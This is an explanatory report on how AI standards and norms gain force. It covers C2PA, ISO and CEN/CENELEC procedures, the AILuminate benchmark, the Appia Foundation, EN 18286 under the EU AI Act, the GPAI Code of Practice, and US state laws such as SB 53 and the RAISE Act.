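In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its specification describes how to attach a record of origin to a picture, video or other file. A camera or AI image generator records how it made the file, calculates a hash (a short code that depends on the file's exact contents), and signs both with a secret digital key. Anyone can later use software to recalculate the hash and check the signature. If someone has altered the file without adding a new signed record, the hashes won't match.

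The signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true, so it matters which products may sign. The coalition set up a conformance programme to check products against its rules. Scott Perry presented the programme in a May 2025 talk, which Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) summarises.

The network effect is weaker here than for MCP. A camera maker gains little from adding records until websites display them, and websites gain little from displaying them until many pictures have them. Some platforms also remove attached data when users upload a file. Forgers have no reason to take part, and most genuine pictures have no record either, so a missing record proves very little.

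C2PA also sought formal status for its specification by submitting it to ISO, where the committee that maintains the PDF format took it up as project 22144. The coalition kept revising the specification in the meantime, so an ISO edition may be older than the version companies use.

### The fast track into a formal body

A consortium's finished specification can become a formal standard. Under ISO's fast-track procedure, a national member or an approved partner organisation proposes an existing text, which goes straight to a vote as a draft international standard, skipping the stages in which a committee would write and revise its own draft. ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology has a similar route for "publicly available specifications", open to organisations it has approved as submitters.

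The Joint Development Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that helps groups write specifications, is one of these submitters. It used this route for the OpenChain specification on managing open-source licences, which became ISO/IEC 5230 in 2020. Companies now declare conformity with ISO/IEC 5230, and OpenChain (2026) reported such a declaration for a project that governs AI agents. Although the text came from a consortium, it has the same formal standing as a standard that a committee drafted from the start.

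A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The industry association Ecma submitted Microsoft's Office file format as a draft of about 6,000 pages. In September 2007 it failed on both counts, with 53 percent of voting members in favour and 26 percent of all votes against. Delegates then had five days to consider about 1,000 proposed changes and settled most of them in bulk. The format passed in 2008.

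The fast track suits a specification that already works, because a committee that redesigned it might break compatibility for existing users. It is less suitable for a document that involves judgements about acceptable risk. National members can comment and ask for changes, but they join after the authors have made the main choices, and it is easiest for them to accept or reject the text.

### AILuminate and its grades

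Some consortia write test methods. MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark tests how a chatbot responds to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons that can cause mass casualties. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts and kept half of them secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

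A group of AI models trained as judges marks each response as acceptable or a violation. The violation rate, *v*, is the share of responses marked as violations. MLCommons compares it with a reference rate, *r*, which it took from some of the safest freely available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column below shows the grades for an illustrative *r* of 2 percent.

| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if *r* = 2% |
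|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *v* below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | *v* less than half of *r* | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | *v* between 0.5 and 1.5 times *r* | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | *v* between 1.5 and 3 times *r* | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | *v* more than 3 times *r* | Above 6% |

Only the top grade has a fixed pass mark. The others compare a system with models that happened to be available in 2024, so "Good" means roughly as safe as a good small model of that time. This was a practical way to start when nobody agreed on an acceptable rate of bad answers, but it doesn't settle what that rate should be. The benchmark also covers only part of the risk. It tests whether a chatbot gives a harmful answer to an ordinary prompt, but not whether the model could carry out a cyberattack or how it would respond to a determined attempt to get around its safeguards.

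Like a shared plug, a shared grade makes it easier for buyers to choose between suppliers, because they can compare them without running their own tests. But developers with poor grades have less reason to publish them than developers with good grades, and the benchmark does not require developers to take part.

### The Appia Foundation

On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation announced the Appia Foundation, which aims to develop open specifications for assessing AI. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens, Mastercard, the testing company Nemko and the insurance firm Armilla AI, but not Anthropic.

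Formal standards often set a requirement without specifying how an assessor should check it. Appia plans to fill this gap with two layers of specifications, one covering what is required and the other how to evaluate it (Linux Foundation, 2026). For example, if a standard required companies to test a system's accuracy, an Appia specification might list suitable tests and the evidence to keep.

Appia intends the evidence of conformity to be reusable. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company builds the language model, a second adapts it to judge candidates, a third connects it to the employer's software, and the employer's staff configure it. Under Appia's plan, the model's developer would show once that the model conforms, and the others would assess only their own parts. This would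 save work in much the same way as MCP, because one assessment can serve many customers. However, a model that is safe by itself may behave differently once another company has retrained it or given it new tools, and separate assessments could miss a fault that only appears when the parts work together.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company helped found Appia so that third parties could check conformity and produce clearer evidence that others can reuse. OpenAI also wants to turn lessons from frontier development into open practices that governments and independent assessors can use. It now takes part in SC 42, although Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had described it as largely absent from the AI committees. This gives a developer's own methods a fairly direct path into an Appia specification and then, perhaps, into a formal standard. Appia Foundation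 expects that some of its specifications may become standards through the adopting bodies' normal procedures.

Clubic's main criticism is that Appia's members will write rules they must later follow. Appia confirms that its members write the specifications, and it plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society. The board can point out a weak requirement but may not be able to stop it. Nemko has a different conflict of interest because it could help write the criteria and then sell assessments against them. The specifications were still in draft at launch, so their strictness was unknown. Appia also says that meeting the specifications would be a technical result, and that each law determines whether this satisfies a legal duty.

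### Why safety thresholds don't spread in the same way

A company that abandons MCP loses access to thousands of tools, so nobody has to force it to stay. A developer that follows a safety threshold, however, can lose money even when society benefits. For example, a safeguard might cost a developer $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which the developer would have paid only $2 million, perhaps through lawsuits. Society would gain $40 million overall, but the developer would lose $8 million.

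Agreement among competitors helps only partly. If $6 million of the cost came from customers leaving for a less careful company, that loss would disappear once everyone adopted the safeguard. The developer would still be $2 million worse off than if nobody had adopted it, and each company could gain by quietly dropping it while the others kept theirs. If legal costs were larger, the agreement might benefit every member, but each could still be tempted to drop the safeguard. The agreement would therefore need someone to check compliance and penalise companies that broke it, which MCP has never needed.

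Customers and insurers can give developers a financial reason to add safeguards. Armilla AI's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said at Appia's launch that shared criteria would let insurers price AI risk. A safeguard can pay for itself if assessed systems cost less to insure or if large customers refuse to buy unassessed ones. This should work best for harms that fall on the buyer, such as losses from a faulty system that approves bad loans. It is less likely to work for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because most of the victims would have no contract with the developer, its customers or their insurers.

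Safety rules can also spread as part of a specification that companies want for other reasons. ITmedia reports that the July 2026 version of MCP tightened authorisation (the checks on what a connected program may do), and developers who want to keep up with the protocol must adapt. But business customers want secure connections anyway. If the maintainers added a burdensome rule that mainly protected outsiders, companies could stay on an older version or make their own copy without it.

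## How a formal committee drafts and approves a standard

When CEN and CENELEC approve a European standard, the national standards bodies that belong to them normally have to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, even if they voted against it. By contrast, a company that dislikes a change to MCP can keep using its own copy. Companies can also ignore a European standard, but because the national bodies can't, the procedure gives them several chances to change a draft or stop it.

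### The stages at ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC (2026) divide a project into seven stages, the first of which is optional.

| Stage | Document | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Preliminary work item | The committee explores a subject that may not be ready | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | The committee's members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
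| Preparatory | Working draft | A working group writes the text | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | Countries comment and the group revises | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | Draft international standard | All member countries vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | Countries vote yes or no | Two months, if the vote takes place |
| Publication | International standard | ISO and IEC publish the text | |

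National bodies, committee secretariats and some partner organisations can propose a project. The committee's participating members, the countries active in its work, then vote. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and in a large committee at least five must also promise to supply experts. Abstentions and votes against without a stated reason don't count. If 26 members of SC 42 voted in favour and 14 voted against, and each of the 14 gave a reason, the proposal would fail with 65 percent. If two of the 14 gave no reason, it would pass with 26 votes out of 38, or 68 percent.

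Countries appoint the experts in the working group, but the experts act in a personal capacity. They work on the draft until they reach consensus. Countries have the most influence over the content at the next stage, when they comment on the committee draft. The committee must respond to every comment, and it can circulate further drafts if disagreements remain.

At the enquiry stage, an ISO draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Microsoft's file format missed both thresholds in 2007. A draft that passes goes straight to publication unless the committee's leaders add a final vote, according to ISO (2020).

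At their default lengths, the ballots and comment periods take 32 weeks, or about 40 with a final vote, not counting the time spent writing. ISO and IEC cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results doesn't count towards the limit, which helps committees that write test methods.

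Committees are also supposed to cancel or convert a project if it would finish so late that the market would adopt another solution first. Frontier AI developers already have their own practices, so a committee could have to cancel or convert a project before finishing a first draft.

### The European procedure and its votes

CEN and CENELEC first check whether an international standard would be enough. If ISO or IEC can take on the work, the European bodies may leave the drafting to them and hold their own vote in parallel. Otherwise, a European committee writes the text if at least five members commit to taking part. These rules come from CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026).

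Once the project starts, members may not publish a national standard that would compete with it, a rule known as standstill. A member that finds an urgent safety problem must instead propose an amendment to the European standard, and the organisations must settle the matter within four months. Four months is fast for a standards body, but OpenAI took about two months to replace GPT-6.1 Astra with a new model.

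When the committee has a finished draft, the national bodies hold a public enquiry in which any interested party can comment. The committee then prepares a final version, and the members hold a Formal Vote on it. After publication, they review the standard within five years and decide whether to confirm, change or withdraw it, according to Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted*.

In CEN, a standard needs 55 percent of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65 percent of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71 percent of the votes weighted by country. Neither counts abstentions.

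For standards that the European Commission has requested, both organisations count the votes twice, once with all members and once with only those from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. If the EEA count passes, the standard is approved. If only the full count passes, the organisations' Technical Boards discuss the matter, and the EEA members decide if the boards can't agree.

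The restriction follows from an EU law that took effect in July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). The British and Turkish standards bodies can therefore help write a standard for the AI Act and vote on it, but they can't determine the result. Large EEA countries have much more power. Germany, France and Italy have over 40 percent of the area's population, so together they could block a CEN standard that every other EEA country supported.

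### What counts as consensus

A committee is supposed to aim for consensus as well as get enough votes. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus differs from unanimity, which means that nobody votes against.

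Under this definition of consensus, one country that dislikes a clause can't hold up a standard indefinitely. But if every consumer group opposed a draft on an important point, there might be no consensus even if the draft had enough votes to pass.

In the working group, the convenor, who leads it, judges whether opposition is sustained and whether the people behind it are important enough. At the end of the enquiry, the committee's secretary makes that judgement, according to ITS Standards' *How we work*, a guide from the field of transport technology. The definition therefore leaves both of them a good deal of discretion. At the Formal Vote, the last and most visible test, CEN simply counts the votes.

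If members can't agree on a full standard, or if the technology is still changing, CEN and CENELEC can publish a Technical Specification, a less demanding document that may later become a standard.

### EN 18286, from request to publication

EN 18286:2026 is the first standard published to support the EU AI Act. It covers the quality management system that the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools.

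The Commission requested standards for the Act in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), slides from JTC 21's secretariat. The project for EN 18286 was not approved until October 2024, according to Smith's newsletter article on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

Two things probably explain much of the 17-month gap. The AI Act was not final until 2024, so the committee did not yet know exactly what the standard had to support. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, also might have saved JTC 21 the work. In May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fully match the Act, and the Commission later concluded that it was unsuitable because it rests on a different understanding of risk.

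Drafting then took about a year. In February 2025 a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. The Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, when the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were then due to take effect. The enquiry on EN 18286 ran for 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

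CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The online catalogue of iTeh Standards, a standards retailer, lists 11 June as the date formal approval closed. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in late July. Slides by BSI (2026), the British standards body, still listed it as unpublished on 21 July, and the two organisations announced its publication on 30 July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*.

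Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists 12 July as the adoption date instead, but CEN and CENELEC's account is the better source for their own decision. The database also records that the Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal in October, the step that gives it legal effect.

The process took 38 months from request to publication, but only 21 from project approval. The 21 months are well within the 36 that ISO and IEC allow, so the committee was not especially slow once it had started. Anthropic published its first safety policy four months after the Commission's request, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by the time EN 18286 came out, but Anthropic didn't need any other organisation to agree to the changes.

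### The shortcuts of October 2025

Other drafts were much further behind. In September 2025 JTC 21's secretariat told EU governments that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. It had already shortened administrative steps and added resources.

At a meeting on 14–16 October, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts, chosen from those already active, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments.

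The boards also allowed standards to skip the Formal Vote after a positive enquiry. If a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it is to start preparing immediately after publication. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

Critics object that these measures undermine consensus. A working group that receives a nearly finished text has less chance to reconcile conflicting views than one that writes the text itself. Skipping the Formal Vote also makes a country's vote at the enquiry final. Suppose a country supports a draft at the enquiry but asks for stricter testing. Normally it would see the revised text before the Formal Vote and could still oppose it. Without that vote, its support has already counted, and it must wait for the next edition to pursue its request.

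CEN and CENELEC defend the measures in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, saying that every draft still goes to the working groups and to an open enquiry. They describe the measures as exceptional and temporary, and say they had to balance timely delivery against inclusiveness and consensus.

ISO skips the final vote by default. CEN's *Voting policy* advises committees to keep the Formal Vote when a draft passes the full count at the enquiry but fails the EEA count, which implies that they may skip it in other cases. The small drafting group and the postponed comments are more serious departures from normal practice than skipping the vote, because they reduce the number of people who can change the text before companies start to use it.

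EN 18286 was about to enter its enquiry when the boards met, so it was probably not one of the six late drafts. CEN and CENELEC did not say in their announcements whether their members held a Formal Vote on it. The committee would have had time to revise the text in the 20 weeks between the end of the enquiry and approval, but outsiders can't tell how many comments it dealt with before publication.

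### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21's participants come from more than 20 countries. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, counted 143 members in a report that Euronews (2025) covered. Of these, 55 percent represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24). Civil society had 9 percent, or about 13 members, which is about as many as four American companies had combined. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google had at least three and Amazon had two.

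The European Commission cites a count that seems to contradict this. A March 2025 questionnaire from JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be right. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 24 consultants as industry. If they described themselves as independent, industry would have only the 54 company representatives among 143 members, or 38 percent. Whether industry has a majority may therefore depend on who pays the consultants. Participants who answer a questionnaire may also differ from those who don't. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on a platform that requires a login.

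EU law gives a formal role in standard-setting to four European organisations that represent interests with less money: Small Business Standards for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for environmental groups and ETUC for trade unions. The EU pays each between about €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for its work on all standards, not only those for AI.

Some of these organisations have considerable influence on JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. At the enquiry, even the active ones can only comment on a draft, because only the national bodies vote. An organisation that has argued for a clause for a year in Brussels may then have to win the same argument in national committees across Europe. These organisations told the Commission that cost and long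 procedures already make it hard to take part.

The Commission defends industry's large role on the grounds that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who know the products, and that companies are the main users of the standards. As with developers' own norms, this argument is stronger for test methods than for judgements about fundamental rights, such as how much discrimination to tolerate from a hiring tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that standards bodies lacked the expertise and legitimacy to decide such matters. It suggested a separate benchmarking institute for questions that JTC 21 avoided or answered badly.

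### The complaint about secrecy

The dispute over numbers is hard to settle because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants and their employers. Their rules keep working documents within the organisations that cooperate in the work. Under their code of conduct, participants also need consent to reveal who else took part or whom those people work for. Even on the internal platform, Commission officials can see only which national body appointed an expert.

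In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that standards with legal effects should follow the same principles of openness as other EU law, and that a few large companies dominated the work on AI. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

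Six months earlier, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had briefly described transparency as a key principle of the standards bodies and pointed to their code of conduct. The Commission's full reply to the Ombudsman, in February 2026, gave much more detail. Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers without votes. CEN and CENELEC report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before deciding whether to cite it.

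The Commission conceded little on secrecy, however. It said it held no data on the experts' employers. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It rejected the rules it uses for its own expert groups because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude the staff of companies that provide AI systems from JTC 21.

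The committee would lose much of its expertise if it excluded people who work for AI companies, but it could publish their employers' names without excluding anyone. The argument about conflicts of interest is therefore only a partial answer to the complaint. The commercial argument is also stronger for drafts than for lists of participants. National bodies sell the finished standards, and a free draft could replace some of those sales, but a list of names could not. The Commission's only comment on membership lists was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

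The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. She wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026, published in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that important issues remained open. The EU's highest court had ruled that the public interest requires access to finished standards, but it had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants.

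Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

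The decision clears only the Commission, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit. The Commission has some leverage over them, because it writes the requests and decides which standards to cite. It could, for instance, ask for the reports it already receives every six months to include a breakdown of participants by employer.

### How far frontier developers take part

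Some frontier developers take part in formal committees. Corporate Europe Observatory counted people from Google and Microsoft on JTC 21, and OpenAI now takes part in SC 42, the international committee. Euronews did not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the companies on JTC 21, but it did not give a full list. Without a public register, nobody outside JTC 21 can check whether either company has joined since.

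A company's name on a list would also reveal little about what it contributes. A Google employee on the committee might know a lot about cloud services and nothing about how Google DeepMind tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Few people run those tests, and working on a standard can mean two or three years of meetings.

Frontier developers have had little reason to attend JTC 21 meetings so far. The European Commission's request to the committee covers AI systems considered high-risk because of their use in areas such as hiring or policing, not the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. Their low attendance is therefore weak evidence that they would refuse to help write a standard for frontier models.

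## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

EN 18286, the quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026, is voluntary. The European Commission cited it as a standard that supports the AI Act in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard's text did not change, but since that date authorities have had to presume that a company following it meets one part of the Act.

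### From a legal requirement to a presumption

The EU has used standards in this way since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach. Legislators write only the essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve, and leave the technical details to European standards. For example, a law might require that toys for small children have no parts they could choke on, and a standard would give the size of the cylinder that testers use to check for such parts. A European standard written for this purpose at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard.

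The AI Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. In 2025, the European Commission replaced its 2023 request for standards to match the Act as adopted. The request covers ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, and specifies which legal requirements the standards should address. JTC 21 then drafts the standards.

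When CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, Commission staff check whether it gives the level of protection the law requires and covers what the Commission requested. If it does, the Commission cannot interfere with the technical content, according to its reply to the Ombudsman. It can therefore refuse to cite a standard but can't rewrite one. For the AI standards, the Commission uses its own experts. When it relied on outside consultants, standards often reached the final review with faults that led to rejection or another round of revision.

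If the review is positive, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which requirements in the Act.

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not comply.

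The Commission can also take the advantage away. If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a cited standard doesn't fully satisfy the law, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What a provider gains from EN 18286

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. Article 17 requires the company to run a quality management system, including written procedures for testing, handling data and reporting serious incidents. Without a standard, the company has to design these procedures itself and persuade an authority that they are good enough. If it follows the standard EN 18286, it is presumed to meet Article 17, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

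The presumption doesn't cover the rest of the Act. It wouldn't help the company if an authority found that its software ranked women below equally qualified men, or that recruiters couldn't override the ranking. Those problems fall under the articles on data and human oversight, and JTC 21 had not finished the standards for those articles by October 2026.

EN 18286 also doesn't free a manufacturer from outside assessment. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. If the product is also a high-risk AI system, they can do this only if they also apply harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter. This condition appears in the amended text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).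 EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is in Section 3, so it does not meet any part of the condition.

Providers may also comply in other ways, although authorities will probably judge the alternatives against the cited standard. For now, following the standard mostly helps providers prepare, because Article 17 doesn't apply until December 2027.

### Two judgments on standards as law

A dispute over crushed rock settled the legal status of cited standards. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The Irish Supreme Court had to decide whether the rock met a European standard, and it asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether the EU court could interpret the standard.

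In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private organisation wrote it. If two companies disagree about a clause in EN 18286, a national court can therefore ask the Court of Justice what the clause means.

The judgment also put pressure on the European Commission, because the court relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. The Commission has since revised its template for requests, has written guidance for the officials who check standards, and has moved citations from the Official Journal's notices series to its legislation series.

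The same judgment limits what a manufacturer gains from the presumption. The court held that the presumption did not bind a national court deciding whether the rock was of merchantable quality under sales law. By the same reasoning, an employer could probably sue over a faulty hiring tool even if the provider had followed every cited standard.

If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it without paying. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to find out what the law requires of a product.

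The judgment concerned the right to request documents from EU institutions. The court did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to put them online for free. A retailer still sells the CEN-CENELEC text of EN 18286 as a PDF, and only buyers get the full document. A rejected job applicant who wants to know what the standard requires of the company behind the software can buy a copy or ask the Commission for one, but both are much less convenient than looking up the AI Act itself.

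### What happened when the standards were late

CEN and CENELEC missed both the original and the extended deadline for most of the AI standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, gives the extended deadline as August 2025, although other accounts put it a year later. The two organisations announced the publication of EN 18286, the first of the standards, three days before the EU AI Act's requirements for many high-risk systems were due to apply.

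Following a standard is voluntary, so the requirements could legally have applied without the standards. But the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The reasons given in its official text on EUR-Lex are the late arrival of standards and other guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date risked significantly raising compliance costs.

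| High-risk systems | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit, policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay can have effects long after these dates, because a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

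The postponement was defensible, because a small company without a standard, or the lawyers it paid, would have had to guess what an authority would accept. But it also shows how much a law can come to depend on voluntary standards, since delays in private committees helped postpone requirements that the EU's legislators had already adopted.

The adopted Regulation sets fixed new dates for the requirements to start. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline in case these never came. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for another extension. If the committees are late again, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard.

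The Regulation also gives the committees more to do. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the text newly requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together. A maker of medical devices, for instance, would prefer one set of tests and documents to two. This should eventually save companies work, but the same experts may first have to write more standards.

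### A code for general-purpose models

Article 40 also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models, but according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission relies instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, civil society and others. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply.

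The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely through society.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the Act's enforcement. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

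The safety chapter builds on the companies' own practice. Signatories each write a safety and security framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Google DeepMind's voluntary framework covers largely the same risks. Signatories must also decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, send the AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents.

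The Code therefore leaves the most difficult judgement to the company, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. But it lets a regulator see the company's reasoning, an important change from a purely voluntary framework, under which a company can keep its internal reports private.

The Code also affects how companies organise their decisions. Signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is sound. They must also describe in their frameworks who holds each one. The Code's wording on this was unclear enough that the European Commission published a report on it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a legal analysis and a checklist for companies.

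Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other adequate way that it complies with the Act. Signatories gain less than they would from following a harmonised standard. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity. A signatory can point to the Code as its way of complying, but the Commission can find a breach without first rebutting a legal presumption.

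Regulation 2026/1744 removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that could have given the Code general validity across the EU. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In late August it sent questions about safety and security measures to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and it was reviewing their answers in October, Arab48 reported. It did not name the companies, and a request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the rules. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's powers over a developer depend partly on which model is involved.

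### California and New York

American states have turned company practice into law more directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

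This wording requires developers to describe how they use standards, but it doesn't name any standard or require developers to meet one. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it had looked at ISO/IEC 42001 and found little in it that applied to dangerous capabilities. But if the developer writes that it follows a standard, it has to follow it. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A voluntary standard can thus become binding on a company that chooses to adopt it in its framework.

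The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" also gives de facto norms a place in the law without a standards body's approval. A report from the Frontier Model Forum might qualify. Regulators and the public would then compare the developers that wrote the report against practices those developers had helped define.

New York's RAISE Act at first referred to standards more loosely. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to review their safety protocols every year in light of changes in their models and "industry best practices". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it close to California's law, including on standards. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and gives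 developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

Neither state sets a level of acceptable danger or offers a presumption of conformity. A California developer that follows an international standard perfectly may be able to use that as evidence, but the attorney general doesn't have to accept it as proof of compliance. However, legislators in both states didn't have to wait for a standards committee, because each law relies mainly on a document that the largest developers had already written. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would override such state laws.

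### Contracts, lawsuits and insurance

A large customer can make a norm binding by putting it in a contract. In December 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to add terms on "unbiased" AI to their contracts for large language models. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. No general law required developers to give their customers such a card, but companies that want to sell to the government now have a commercial reason to produce one. But the requirement includes little about quality, so an agency with no one able to judge a card may accept one with little detail.

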